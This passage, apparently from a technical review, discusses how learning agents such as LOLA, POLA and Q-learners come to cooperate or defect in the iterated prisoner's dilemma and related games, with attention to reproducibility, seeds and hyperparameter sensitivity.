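| 1.33 | table | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.96 | 0.13 |
| 1.33 | network | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| 1.33 | altered table | 0.76 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.99 | 0.18 |
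| 1.6 | table | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 1.6 | network | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 1.6 | altered table | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.08 |

Most players returned cooperation under all three parameterisations, a large improvement on LOLA with a network. Full invariance would make the three rows for each f identical, but at f = 1.33, the probability of cooperating after a round in which the player cooperated and its opponent defected ranges from 0.08 with a table to 0.45 with a network.

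The results at f = 1.1 may also look better than they are. Against a player who behaves like the network average there, a partner who defects once and then cooperates again saves 0.45 but loses about 0.54 cooperative moves worth 0.55 each, or 0.30 in total. The partner therefore gains by defecting, yet the player could still pass the test for TFT, which allows forgiveness up to 65%. Since these are averages, some individual players may have been strict enough to deter defection.

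A separate experiment at f = 1.33 suggests that LOLA is less sensitive to how the opponent is modelled than to how the player's own policy is represented. The players used ordinary tables, but each modelled its opponent with a table, an altered table or a network. With a network as the opponent model, LOLA did well, cooperating 100% of the time after mutual cooperation and only 3% of the time after CD. It failed with an altered table of a slightly different form, while POLA succeeded with all three models. Zhao and colleagues think the opponent's assumed step is less sensitive because it usually just points towards defection everywhere, whereas the player's own update has to reach reciprocity through second derivatives.

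### Networks that remember the whole game

POLA-DiCE is the version of POLA for games where players have to estimate gradients from play. It uses the DiCE estimator and takes a fixed number of steps on each maximisation. If it took only one step for the player's own update and used no penalties, it would be identical to LOLA-DiCE.

Zhao and colleagues tested LOLA and POLA in an IPD of 50 rounds at f = 1.33. The policies were gated recurrent networks, which keep a memory of all earlier moves. Over ten seeds, POLA players nearly always cooperated with each other and defected with high probability against a scripted opponent that always defected. LOLA players sometimes learned reciprocity but often learned to defect unconditionally. POLA players who had to infer their opponent's policy from its moves behaved much like those with direct access to it.

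Zhao and colleagues set LOLA's look-ahead rate η to 0.05. They also tried 0.005, 0.015, 0.02, 0.03, 0.07, 0.1 and 0.2, with similar or worse results. Trying a few other values of δ and adding a second look-ahead step did not help either. The failure is therefore unlikely to come from η alone, although they tested combinations of η and δ less thoroughly.

Whether parameterisation caused this is less clear. Besides using networks, these players had a longer memory than those in the tabular game, and their gradients were noisy. POLA-DiCE also differs from LOLA-DiCE in both its penalties and its number of steps. In each update, a POLA player took 200 small steps while the opponent's starting policy stayed the same, whereas LOLA players took one step before both policies changed. Changing β_out from 30 to 200 made little difference to the results. A run with 200 steps and no penalty would help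 to separate the effect of the penalties from that of the extra steps.

The other player's assumed response was only two steps long. The penalty has no effect on the first step, because its gradient is zero when the old and new strategies are the same. In this experiment, POLA therefore modelled its opponent as something close to an ordinary gradient learner, and most of any gain in invariance must have come from the player's own 200 steps.

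One POLA update used 1.2 million games (200 steps, each with three batches of 2,000 games), compared with 4,000 for one LOLA update. Zhao and colleagues made the comparison fairer by plotting progress against the number of small steps, since POLA needs only 1.5 times as many games per step as LOLA. They tried to save games by reusing each batch for several of the player's own steps, but reciprocity then appeared much less consistently. POLA also has more settings to tune, and its results were sensitive to β_in and the size of the assumed steps.

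### The coin game and an error in its code

In the coin game on a 3×3 grid, POLA players collected a larger share of their own coins than LOLA players and came close to the best possible score. They also defected against a scripted player that always took the nearest coin. LOLA players quickly learned to defect unconditionally, and their training was highly unstable after that. Trying values of η from 0.001 to 0.2 did not change this. Because the LOLA players defected so early, they look like they failed to find cooperation rather than found it and lost it.

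The result seems to contradict Foerster and colleagues, who found that about 80% of the coins LOLA players picked up were their own colour. But the original code contained errors. For example, the red player always got the coin when both players reached it at the same moment. Zhao and colleagues state that such errors make the published coin-game results irreproducible. In their corrected game, both players collect the coin when they reach it together. Earlier tests that split the coin between them gave very similar results.

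The error made the game unequal, because the blue player could never win a contested coin. It is unclear whether this made cooperation easier or harder to learn, because the new experiment, besides correcting the error, used shorter games, larger networks of a different type, and LOLA-DiCE instead of the original estimator. LOLA's poor scores there show that its success doesn't carry over to this setup, but we can't tell from them what the original players would have done in a corrected game.

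The tabular IPD result has held up better. Lee, Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with exact gradients in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (2026). They got −1.04 per round for LOLA and −1.98 for naive learners, both within 0.02 of the original figures. They also reproduced the main comparison between LOLA and outer POLA.

### Later tests of POLA

Aghajohari, Cooijmans and colleagues (2024), in *Best Response Shaping*, retrained POLA in the coin game from its published code, with six seeds. POLA players scored 0.23 per step against each other, while two unconditional cooperators scored 0.34. POLA players scored −0.03 against an always-defector, much better than the −0.31 of an unconditional cooperator. They therefore learned to punish defection, but they cooperated less fully than the original results suggest.

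They also didn't punish defection reliably. Aghajohari and colleagues played them against a search program that simulates many continuations of the game before each move to approximate the best reply to a fixed opponent. By defecting some of the time, the program earned more than an unconditional cooperator did against the same players. A test against an always-defector would not reveal this weakness, because a player can respond well to constant defection and still let occasional defections go unpunished. The players were scored only after training, so we can't tell whether their reciprocity had eroded or had never been strong enough.

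Larger grids are harder still. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) compared POLA with their own method, LOQA, which assumes that the opponent favours moves with higher expected returns and doesn't simulate the opponent's learning steps. On the 3×3 grid, POLA took eight hours to train and LOQA took two. The comparison set three standards for how well trained agents cooperate with each other and resist an always-defector. On larger grids, none of the three POLA runs at each size met the strictest standard, while all LOQA runs met it up to 6×6. One possible reason is that retaliating takes several moves on a large grid, so random play rarely reveals its benefit. The comparison used the settings from POLA's published code at every size, and retuning them might have helped.

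POLA may have no advantage over LOLA when policies are tables, where parameterisation is less of a problem. Lee and colleagues entered tabular versions of both in an IPD tournament. Each had to infer its opponents' strategies and had 50 matches of 20 rounds to learn. LOLA came second of nine methods with 1.96 points per round and POLA fifth with 1.79, where mutual cooperation earns 3. On a scale from 0 for the worst method to 1 for the best, LOLA scored 0.43 against a copy of itself and POLA 0.06. POLA exploited naive learners more than LOLA did, earning 3.75 per round to their 1.26. The payoffs differed from those in POLA's own experiments, and 50 updates may have been too few for it to reach cooperation.

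None of these tests followed POLA players long after they had begun to cooperate. Aghajohari and colleagues noticed that LOQA players in the IPD became less likely to retaliate after their games had come to consist entirely of cooperation. The same could happen with POLA-DiCE. Its penalty measures changes in behaviour only in situations that occur in the sampled games, so once both players cooperate steadily, it hardly restrains changes in how they would respond to a defection. In a network, those responses can shift as a side effect of learning about other situations.

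## Learning rates and seeds: two sets of experiments with agents that can see each other's policies

Most IPD papers show LOLA's results for only a few combinations of look-ahead rate η, step size δ and seed. Two studies tried many more, in a dilemma played only once. Each player's choice can still depend on the other's, because each has some access to the other's policy.

### Reciprocity without repetition

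In a single round, a player has no earlier move to respond to, but can respond to a prediction of the other player's move. Caspar Oesterheld's program εGroundedFairBot (FairBot below) does this. With a small probability ε, it cooperates outright. Otherwise, it simulates the other program's play against it and copies the simulated move. When two FairBots play each other, each simulation can start another, and the chain ends when one of them cooperates outright. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, compare this chain to a repeated game in which players see only the previous move and the game ends with probability ε after each round.

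Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied players who can learn such policies. Each policy has four probabilities: s is the chance of simulating the opponent, v the chance of cooperating without a simulation, and p and q the chances of cooperating after simulated cooperation and simulated defection. If x₁ and x₂ are the players' overall chances of cooperating, Hutter's formulas imply

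x₂ = (1 − s₂)v₂ + s₂q₂ + s₂(p₂ − q₂)x₁

This has the same form as the equation for Wolfe and Plotkin's reactive players, with a degree of reciprocity r = s(p − q). Hutter's payoffs are 30 for mutual cooperation, 10 for mutual defection, 40 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, so b = 30 and c = 10. Cooperating more therefore raises a player's payoff only if the other player's r is above c/b, which is one third here.

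The incentives are thus the same as in an undiscounted IPD between reactive players. But some IPD strategies have no counterpart here, and Hutter points out that win-stay, lose-shift is impossible because a player can't respond to its own last move. The two players' chains of predictions can also have different lengths, whereas IPD players share one history.

The players in *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* see much less of each other's policies. Each receives only a noisy number that measures how different the two policies are. A policy might cooperate whenever this number is below some limit. If one player lowers its limit to defect more often, the policies become less alike, so the other player defects more often too. This deters defection, but the players respond to a difference between policies rather than to a move. These experiments are therefore better evidence about how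 steadily LOLA learns than about tit-for-tat.

### Low, middle and high look-ahead rates

Hutter fixed δ at 1 and trained 100 pairs of LOLA learners for 1,000 steps at each of seven values of η, from 0.1 to 100. All probabilities started near one half. At small η the learners ended up defecting. Near η = 3δ, mutual cooperation was almost certain. At higher values of η, cooperation was less certain but still the most likely outcome. Pairs of SOS learners produced much the same pattern.

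The first learning step explains much of this. In the table below, the middle column is calculated from Hutter's formulas for players who start at exactly one half. The last column gives Hutter's measured payoffs, except in the first row, where it gives the payoff from constant defection.

| η | r after the first step | Average payoff after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.07 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 28.8 |
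| 3 | 0.39 | 29.8 |
| 10 | 0.15 | 29.0 |
| 30 | 0.14 | 23.9 |

As in the IPD, the plain gradient at first favours defection, while the shaping term raises r. At η = 0.1, the shaping term is too weak to bring r near one third before the players learn to defect. At η = 1 and η = 3, a single step takes r past one third, and from then on the plain gradient favours cooperation as well.

At η = 10, the shaping term nearly disappears. Hutter's version of LOLA doesn't use the first-order expansion, so each learner evaluates its influence at the point the opponent would reach after the assumed step. That step would take the opponent's p and q from 0.5 to about 0.002, where the sigmoid is almost flat and further influence appears to have little effect. Most pairs still cooperated eventually, perhaps because gradients shrink as players defect more, which shortens the assumed step again.

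More generally, Hutter attributes the decline to the learner's assumption that its opponent will keep following its current gradient, which becomes less accurate the further ahead the learner looks.

The value 3δ is not a general rule. Hutter never varied δ, which multiplies both terms of the update and so doesn't affect their balance, which depends on η and the size of the payoffs. The overall pattern also holds in the IPD. When Hutter repeated the sweep there with the same payoffs, averaged per round, and a discount factor of 0.99, mutual cooperation was again the most likely outcome at intermediate values, roughly from 1 to 10.

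A LOLA learner gained no clear advantage from looking further ahead than its opponent either. When a learner with η = 3 met one with η = 1, their average payoffs were 29.4 and 29.6, a difference within the margin of error.

### Starting from cooperation

To find out whether naive learners could at least maintain cooperation, Hutter started some pairs close to FairBot, with s, v and p at about 95% and q at about 5%, which gives an r of about 0.86. Two LOLA learners kept cooperating for all 1,000 steps. Two naive learners also cooperated at first, but their cooperation began to decline after a few hundred steps.

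Against a near-FairBot, a player does better by cooperating outright than by simulating, because outright cooperation avoids setting off retaliation. Naive learners therefore simulate less over time, which lowers s and with it r. Reciprocity erodes and then cooperation collapses, and Hutter could see this in the policies' four probabilities. In the LOLA pairs, the shaping term kept s close to 1, although these learners also became more forgiving than FairBot.

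In the runs from random starts with η = 1, even the LOLA learners' payoffs still fluctuated considerably after step 200, though they came close to 30. Hutter interprets this as a sign that the learners were still trying to take advantage of each other.

Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, studied naive learners whose reciprocity couldn't erode. Each player adjusts one parameter, and its chance of cooperating is the sigmoid of that parameter plus a fixed number k times the other player's, so raising its own parameter makes both players more cooperative. They prove that learners starting near one half move towards cooperation if k is above a threshold, which is c/b in a donation game. They tried 100 values of k between 0 and 1.5, with 20 random starts each, and the learners switched from defection to cooperation close to the predicted threshold.

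Initial values mattered more when the players also had to learn how strongly to respond to each other. Pairs that began with the equivalent of k = 1.5 reached high payoffs, but pairs that began with no response to either parameter didn't reliably learn to cooperate. The successful pairs updated their responsiveness with a step size one-twentieth of the one they used for their own parameter, which may have kept that responsiveness from gradually weakening over the 1,000 steps.

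Todorov and colleagues also show that naive learning can lead towards cooperation that is not an equilibrium. At k = 0.7, above the threshold of 3/7 for their payoffs, a player facing a full cooperator could gain about one point by moving to a very different parameter value. The researchers searched the whole range of values because small gradient steps don't reveal such a gain.

### The same settings with new seeds

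*Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* tested LOLA in 128 settings, combining eight values of δ with eight values of η, all between 0.0003 and 1, each with and without the first-order expansion. The policies were neural networks with almost 9,000 parameters. Each setting had five runs with different seeds, and each run lasted 30,000 learning steps. Each player's loss was 1 under full cooperation, 5 under mutual defection, and in between under partial cooperation. A run counted as a success if both players' losses were below 5 at the end.

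Only six settings succeeded with at least three of the five seeds. The researchers ran each of these six with 20 new seeds:

| η | δ | First-order expansion | Below 5 throughout the last 5,000 steps | Below 5 only more recently | Average loss in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 0.0003 | no | 5 | 1 | 4.52 |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | no | 1 | 0 | 4.67 |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | no | 5 | 7 | 3.58 |
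| 0.0003 | 0.003 | yes | 3 | 7 | 4.30 |
| 0.0003 | 0.003 | no | 4 | 3 | 4.51 |
| 0.0003 | 0.001 | yes | 4 | 1 | 4.34 |

Runs in the fifth column had losses below 5 for the last 50 steps but not for all of the last 5,000. Of the 120 new runs, 41 succeeded, or about a third, although each of these settings had succeeded at least 60% of the time in the first round. We should expect a drop like this after picking the best of many settings based on five runs each. If all 128 settings had a true success rate of one in five, about seven of them would reach three successes out of five by luck.

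The successes were also modest. In the best setting, the average loss of 3.58 corresponds to about 36% of the possible improvement over mutual defection. In the other five settings, the figure was 18% or less. Hutter's ratio of η to δ does not help predict these results, since η was smaller than δ in five of the six settings.

Losses often jumped by large amounts from one step to the next, so success also depended on when training stopped. According to the paper, one successful run would have failed if training had ended somewhat earlier, and most successful runs looked similar. The table supports this, since 19 of the 41 successful runs had at least one player's loss at 5 or above at some point in the last 5,000 steps.

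The final losses can also hide cooperation that existed earlier in training. With δ = η = 0.001, one seed produced one of the clearest successes in the experiment, while the other four produced nothing significant. In one of those four runs, the players partially cooperated for a while but stopped before training ended.

### Does cooperation survive without LOLA?

After the LOLA phase, the researchers switched to alternating best-response learning, a form of naive learning, for up to 500 turns per player. In each turn, one player stayed fixed while the other took many small gradient steps to reduce its own loss, keeping only steps that did not increase it. If cooperation survives this phase, neither player can easily find a small change that reduces its loss, so cooperation no longer depends on LOLA.

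In two settings, both with η = 0.0003 and δ = 0.003, both losses were below 5 at the end of this phase for at least three of the five seeds. In 20 further runs of each setting, 25 of the 40 pairs achieved this, with average losses of about 4.3. Only four of these 25 had also kept losses below 5 throughout the last 5,000 LOLA steps, so not all of them are cases of cooperation surviving. In some runs, LOLA had failed to produce cooperation, and best-response learning then led to a result slightly better than mutual defection. LOLA had presumably left these players with policies that rewarded similarity, though they were not yet using this to cooperate.

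A pretraining method worked far more reliably. Before being paired, each policy learned to do well both against an exact copy of itself and against randomly generated policies. These policies cooperated when the measured difference between the two players' policies was small and moved towards defection as it grew. Each pair then went through 1,000 turns of best-response learning, and partial cooperation remained in 26 of 28 runs. Without pretraining, none of 26 runs ended in cooperation, and in every run at least one player did worse than under mutual defection.

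Best-response learning can therefore preserve some cooperation that it can't find by itself. A player gains nothing by cooperating with similar policies if the other player's policy ignores similarity, so neither player has a reason to start. Pretraining solves this by supplying the conditional policy in advance, whereas LOLA has to discover it. The researchers chose the pretraining settings after exploratory runs, so 26 out of 28 is best compared with LOLA's most successful settings rather than with all 128.

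The pretrained players cooperated almost fully when best-response learning began, but they soon unlearned some of that cooperation and ended with an average loss of 2.77. The remaining cooperation seems to have been stable. The researchers made 10,000 small random changes to each final policy, and in 25 of the 26 successful runs none of these changes helped the player. Before best-response learning, nearly half of such changes had helped.

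Hutter's naive learners, by contrast, started near FairBot and were losing cooperation after a few hundred steps. Step size may be part of the reason. Hutter's players updated their policies simultaneously with a step size of δ = 1, whereas the players in the similarity experiments took turns, used step sizes of at most 0.00003 and rejected harmful steps. The games and policies also differed, so we can't tell which difference mattered.

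### Seeds, sweeps and stopping rules

Published success rates can also depend on changes to the code. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) used the official LOLA code for the IPD and the coin game, but "slightly modified it to increase the stability". Its LOLA players cooperated in the IPD even with partners from other training runs, which suggests that separately trained players learn compatible strategies. But without a comparison with the original code, this result doesn't show how reliable unmodified LOLA is. Stastny and colleagues also selected the settings that gave the best joint results for players trained together. In a bargaining version of the coin game, they discarded runs in which neither player learned to collect coins.

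Choices like these are common and often reasonable. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, lowered the learning rate because results under the default settings varied greatly between seeds. Readers still need to know about such choices, because a success rate after tuning doesn't show how often the method works with other settings.

Five seeds are too few to estimate a success rate. If three of five runs succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 15% to 95%. For 12 successes in 20 runs it is 36% to 81%, and for 60 in 100 it is about 50% to 70%. Comparisons between methods have the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites an analysis of Atari games in which comparing methods on five runs per game made a useless change look beneficial about half the time.

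A report should also give results for every learning rate tried, including the ones that failed. Hutter's learners would look like reliable cooperators if the report covered only η = 3, or reliable defectors if it covered only η = 0.1. Zhao and colleagues' list of the values of η at which LOLA failed was useful for the same reason. The report should also state the players' memory and the discount factor. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) argues that cooperation rates are properties of the algorithm, memory and discount factor together, so we may learn little about learning rules by comparing players with different kinds of memory.

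Finally, researchers should choose the length of training before they see the results, because it can affect which method looks stable. If Hutter had stopped after 100 steps in the runs that began near FairBot, the naive learners would have appeared to maintain cooperation just as the LOLA learners did.

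## Q-learners: cooperation by win-stay, lose-shift and how it is lost

Q-learners, like naive gradient learners, ignore their effect on the other player's learning, but two of them often end up cooperating. They usually play win-stay, lose-shift rather than tit-for-tat, so their cooperation can survive occasional mistakes, but only when the temptation to defect is fairly small.

### A table of values

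A Q-learner stores estimates, called Q-values, instead of probabilities. Each Q-value is the discounted total that the player expects if it makes a certain move in a certain situation and chooses the best-looking moves after that. With one round of memory there are four situations and two moves, so the table has eight entries. Q(CD, D), for example, is the value of defecting after a round in which the player cooperated and the other defected. After each round, the learner updates the entry it has just used:

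new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + δ × (payoff + γ × best Q-value in the new situation − old Q(s, a))

The learner moves the entry a fraction δ of the way towards the value estimated from the latest round. With δ = 1, the new estimate replaces the old one.

The learner normally makes the move with the higher value, but with a small probability ε it explores. In some studies exploring means making the lower-valued move, and in others it means choosing at random, which produces half as many lower-valued moves for the same ε. Only the order of the two values matters, so a tiny change in one can switch a player from nearly always cooperating in a given situation to nearly always defecting.

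### Learners without a memory

The simplest Q-learner ignores the previous round and keeps one value for each move. Take a mild dilemma with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2, so that a player gets 1 from mutual cooperation, 0 from mutual defection, 1.2 from defecting alone and −0.2 from cooperating alone. Let γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, and suppose both players value cooperation at 10 and defection at 9.9.

If player A now defects once by accident, player B's value for cooperation drops to 9.88, and B defects in the next round. That lowers A's value for cooperation to 9.88 as well. A's accidental defection has already raised its value for defection to 9.93, so both defect in the third round. The payoff for mutual defection is low enough that both then return to cooperation, but the gap between their values for cooperation and defection has shrunk from 0.1 to about 0.05, so the next accident can start the same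 sequence more easily.

B defected only because its two estimates were close together, although its defection looks like retaliation. Neither player can learn that defection brings punishment, because neither can tell a round that follows a defection from any other. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2025) summarises a proof by Banchio and Mantegazza about an averaged version of such learners. An equilibrium in which defection has the higher value always exists, but no equilibrium exists in which cooperation does. For some payoffs and exploration rates, there is another equilibrium in which the two values are equal and the players cooperate part of the time.

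### Why win-stay, lose-shift and not tit-for-tat

When players remember only the last round and rarely explore, only three strategies can be stable when both players use them: always-defect; win-stay, lose-shift; and a one-round version of grim trigger, which cooperates only after mutual cooperation. A strategy is stable here if its move in every situation is the best reply to a player using the same strategy.

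Tit-for-tat fails this test because the best reply to it is to cooperate in every situation, if the learner values future rewards enough. A Q-learner would discover this by exploring and stop punishing.

Win-stay, lose-shift passes because punishing is in the player's own interest. After one player defects alone, both players defect once and then return to cooperation. A player that cooperated instead of punishing would get the worst payoff and delay that return by a round. Occasional stray defections therefore give the players no reason to forgive.

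Without exploration, the strategy is stable under the same condition as before, γ > c/(b − c). Bertrand and colleagues mostly used payoffs of 3.6 for mutual cooperation, 2 for mutual defection, 3.8 for defecting alone and 1.8 for cooperating alone. These give b = 1.8 and c = 0.2, so the strategy is stable for any γ above 0.125. In LOLA's game, no discount factor is high enough.

Grim trigger would still be stable in LOLA's game, according to the conditions that Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) derived for a closely related learning rule in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*. But a single accidental defection stops cooperation. If each player moves at random 1% of the time, this happens about once in 100 rounds of cooperation. Cooperation then resumes only when both players happen to cooperate in the same round, and the chance of that is about one in 40,000 per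 round. The success of Q-learners in milder games therefore doesn't suggest that they would do as well as LOLA in LOLA's game.

### From always-defect to cooperation with one shared table

Bertrand and colleagues prove that Q-learners can move from always-defect to win-stay, lose-shift in self-play, where a single Q-table chooses both players' moves. At the start, the table favours defection in every situation and the previous round counts as mutual defection. The learners do not explore at first.

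The theorem requires "optimistic" starting values, which are higher than what the players will actually earn by defecting. With γ = 0.6 and the payoffs above, permanent mutual defection is worth 2/(1 − 0.6) = 5 and permanent cooperation is worth 9. A pair that alternates between mutual cooperation and mutual defection values the defecting rounds at 6.5. The conditions are:

- Q(DD, C) is between 5 and 6.5.
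- Q(CC, C) is between 6.5 and 9, and higher than Q(DD, D).

The table below applies the update to one set of starting values that meets these conditions, with δ = 0.1.

| | Q(DD, D) | Q(DD, C) | Q(CC, D) | Q(CC, C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| After round 17 | 5.999 | 6 | 8 | 7.5 |
| After round 19 | 5.999 | 6.24 | 7.77 | 7.5 |
| After round 21 | 5.999 | 6.44 | 7.58 | 7.5 |
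| After round 23 | 5.999 | 6.61 | 7.42 | 7.5 |
| Long run | 5.999 | 6.76 | 7.42 | 9 |

For 17 rounds both players defect and get 2, which pulls Q(DD, D) down towards 5. Once it falls below 6, the untested value of cooperating, both cooperate. Q(CC, D) is still the higher value after mutual cooperation, so they defect again and begin to alternate. Each of these defections leads back to mutual defection, so Q(CC, D) falls too. After round 23 it is below 7.5, and from round 24 both players cooperate permanently.

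If Q(DD, C) had started below 5, the players would have defected forever and never found cooperation. If Q(CC, C) had started below 6.5, they would have kept alternating.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Bertrand and colleagues suggest letting the players move at random first to get starting values. At these payoffs, the starting values are 7.25 for defecting and 7.05 for cooperating in every situation, which violates two of the inequalities. With δ = 0.1, the updates still lead to permanent cooperation from round 10.

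The players in this theorem learn only part of win-stay, lose-shift. They share one table and don't explore, so they always make the same move and neither ever defects alone. In effect, they choose jointly between 3.6 and 2, and the payoffs of 3.8 and 1.8 play no part in the steps of the proof. The players also never update their responses to a one-sided defection, so the punishing half of win-stay, lose-shift is left over from the always-defect strategy they started with.

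### Adding exploration and neural networks

A second theorem allows exploration, so players do sometimes defect alone. If ε and δ are small enough, the players reach a cooperative strategy with high probability, in a number of rounds proportional to 1/δ. But this strategy may be either win-stay, lose-shift or the alternating strategy from the middle of the example, under which the players cooperate in only half of the rounds. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that they will stay with it once they reach it.

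Bertrand and colleagues ran each of several combinations of δ and ε 100 times, with optimistic starting values and 2,000 rounds per run. Smaller values of both made cooperation more likely, and no run cooperated at ε = 0.2. They say this is because win-stay, lose-shift is no longer stable at that value, but solving their equations for these payoffs shows that it is stable up to about ε = 0.26. At ε = 0.2, cooperating after mutual cooperation is still better than defecting, but only by 0.12, compared with 0.76 without exploration. Random variation in the estimates could easily reverse such a small difference.

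They also tested deep Q-learning, in which a neural network replaces the table. The network played first against a random opponent and then against itself, while exploration fell from 50% to 1%. In the five runs shown, the players went from always defecting to win-stay, lose-shift, but by a different route than in the proof. The players began to cooperate first after being exploited, then after mutual defection, and then after mutual cooperation. Around iteration 6,000 they stopped cooperating after being exploited, which completed the strategy. This was also self-play, so we can't tell from it whether two separately trained networks would do the same.

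### Two separate tables: retaliating or tolerating

Two players with their own tables can learn different strategies, and one can learn to exploit the other. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) studied such pairs in the mild dilemma described above, with b = 1.2 and c = 0.2. All values started near zero, the value of permanent defection in this game, so optimistic starting values can't explain any cooperation. The players had to discover its benefits by exploring, which they did 10% of the time at first and 1% later.

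Ding and colleagues averaged 50 runs for each combination of δ and γ, measuring cooperation over six million rounds after an initial learning period. They describe a small δ as strong memory, because old experience then fades slowly. All players remembered just one round of moves. Four settings illustrate the range of outcomes:

| δ | γ | What the players mostly did |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | Cooperated, and returned to cooperation after one round of mutual defection |
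| 0.5 | 0.9 | Mixed mutual cooperation with mutual defection, and often let a one-sided defection go unpunished |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | Defected |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | Mostly defected, with unstable returns to cooperation |

At the edge of the cooperative region, some pairs settled into a pattern in which one player always cooperated and the other defected every second round. The exploiter averages 1.1 per round. The other player averages 0.4, which is less than the 1 from mutual cooperation but more than the 0 from mutual defection.

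Whether the exploited player does better by tolerating exploitation or retaliating depends on the discount factor γ. At γ = 0.9, retaliating once and then returning to cooperation is worth 9 to that player, while continuing to be exploited is worth 4.3. At γ = 0.5 the values are 1 and 1.2, so tolerating is better. Ding and colleagues set the two values equal to find the lowest discount factor that supports high cooperation, which is about 0.57 in this game.

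A second condition concerns the exploiter's step size, δ. At γ = 0.9, the exploiter values defecting after mutual cooperation at 11.05, compared with 10 for lasting cooperation. If the tolerant player happens to defect in the same round, the outcome is worth only 9, so the exploiter lowers its estimate for defecting by 2.05δ. The estimate reaches 10 if δ is about 0.51. For other discount factors, the corresponding step size is δ = 0.2/(1.2 − γ²). In the simulations, the cooperative region ended close to this line.

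The formula locates the boundary well but doesn't explain why the pairs cooperate below it. Taken alone, it implies that larger steps bring the exploiter back to cooperation sooner, but the simulated pairs cooperated when steps were small. Ding and colleagues argue more broadly that cooperation requires predictable players, and that small steps make players' preferences more stable.

For example, suppose two players have settled into win-stay, lose-shift at γ = 0.9. After mutual cooperation, each values cooperating at 10 and defecting at 9.3. If one player then defects by accident, the update rule lowers the other's value for cooperating by 2.1δ. If δ is above one third, that value falls below 9.3, so the other player will defect the next time both have cooperated. With δ = 0.5, for instance, it falls to 8.95. With δ = 0.1 it falls only to 9.79, and it would take four such accidents in quick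 succession to have the same effect.

Ding and colleagues call tolerance a possible precursor of a crisis in cooperation. Their main evidence comes from comparing pairs with different learning settings, so it shows that tolerance is common near the settings where cooperation fails, not that an individual pair becomes more tolerant shortly before its cooperation collapses. They leave the search for early-warning signals to future work. Tolerance also arises differently in Q-learners than in gradient learners, which drift towards forgiveness even when they take tiny steps.

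### When random variation helps

Barfuss and Meylahn also gave each player its own table. They used Expected SARSA, a variant of Q-learning. Q-learning values the next situation by the better of its two entries, while Expected SARSA uses their average, weighted by how often the player makes each move. They separated the randomness due to exploration from the randomness due to learning from particular rounds instead of from the average result of the two current strategies.

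They first removed the second kind by letting the players learn from exact averages. When each player switched completely to its best reply at every update, at most one in 64 starting pairs of strategies reached win-stay, lose-shift. With δ and ε both below about 0.1, up to 40–50% of 250 random starts did. So even players who knew each other's current strategy exactly cooperated more often if they responded to it gradually.

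Barfuss and Meylahn then reintroduced the variation that exact averages remove. The players kept their strategies fixed for a batch of rounds, then updated them using the batch's average results. With batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, γ = 0.99, δ = 0.3 and ε = 0.1, more than 80% of 1,000 runs reached win-stay, lose-shift. With exact averages, a step size that large had led most starting points to always-defect. The batch learners needed on the order of 100,000 rounds, while players in another experiment who updated after every round needed about a million.

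They suggest that random variation can dislodge a pair from any of the three stable strategies, but least easily from win-stay, lose-shift. The share of runs in the other two strategies rose at first and then fell, as this explanation predicts. They present it as a hypothesis because no one has yet analyzed the variation mathematically. The percentages count the runs that are cooperating at a given time, so individual pairs may still stop cooperating and start again. Bertrand and colleagues describe separate learners this way, as switching between strategies but mostly using win-stay, lose-shift.

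More exploration can reduce cooperation. In Barfuss and Meylahn's tests, ε = 0.3 led to little cooperation, while very low exploration made learning slow. Ding and colleagues measured the effect by switching exploration off after four million rounds. At δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, exploration had increased cooperation when the temptation to defect was small and reduced it when the temptation was larger. With δ = 0.5 or 0.9, exploration made little difference.

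This mixed result is compatible with Barfuss and Meylahn's, because the variation they found helpful comes from sampling rather than exploration. Ding and colleagues, however, present the two results as a contrast.

### Deep learners with longer histories

Cooperation is harder to get from separate neural networks, at least in the experiments in Barnett and Burden's *Oases of Cooperation* (2022). They tested deep Q-networks and PPO, which adjusts the policy directly and so is not a form of Q-learning. Games lasted 100 rounds, and the agents could see all earlier moves.

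Barnett and Burden wanted agents that cooperate without being open to exploitation, so they measured how often an agent's move matched tit-for-tat's in a sample of possible histories. An agent that always cooperates or always defects scores about 0.5. Training against a fixed tit-for-tat player produced mostly such agents, because that training doesn't reward being ready to punish.

They then used an opponent that plays tit-for-tat until a random round and defects from then on. The best agents now scored about 0.85. This still doesn't prove that the agents can't be exploited, because the score doesn't measure how much an opponent could gain in the remaining 15% of histories.

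These results depended strongly on the settings. Deep Q-networks learned something close to tit-for-tat only within a sharply bounded range of learning rates. Outside it, they mostly learned to always defect. The best setting for PPO was a learning rate of 0.0001 with γ = 0.96. At the neighbouring setting in the sweep, 0.0003 with γ = 0.95, the agent's moves had no relation to tit-for-tat.

When two deep Q-networks learned together, they defected across the settings tried. In the games they played, they seemed to follow tit-for-tat perfectly because each answered defection with defection, but the sampled histories showed that they would have defected after cooperation too. Pairs of PPO agents also defected most of the time. Barnett and Burden suspected that the fixed game length was the cause, because a player has no reason to cooperate in a round it knows is the last, but ending games at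 a random round didn't help.

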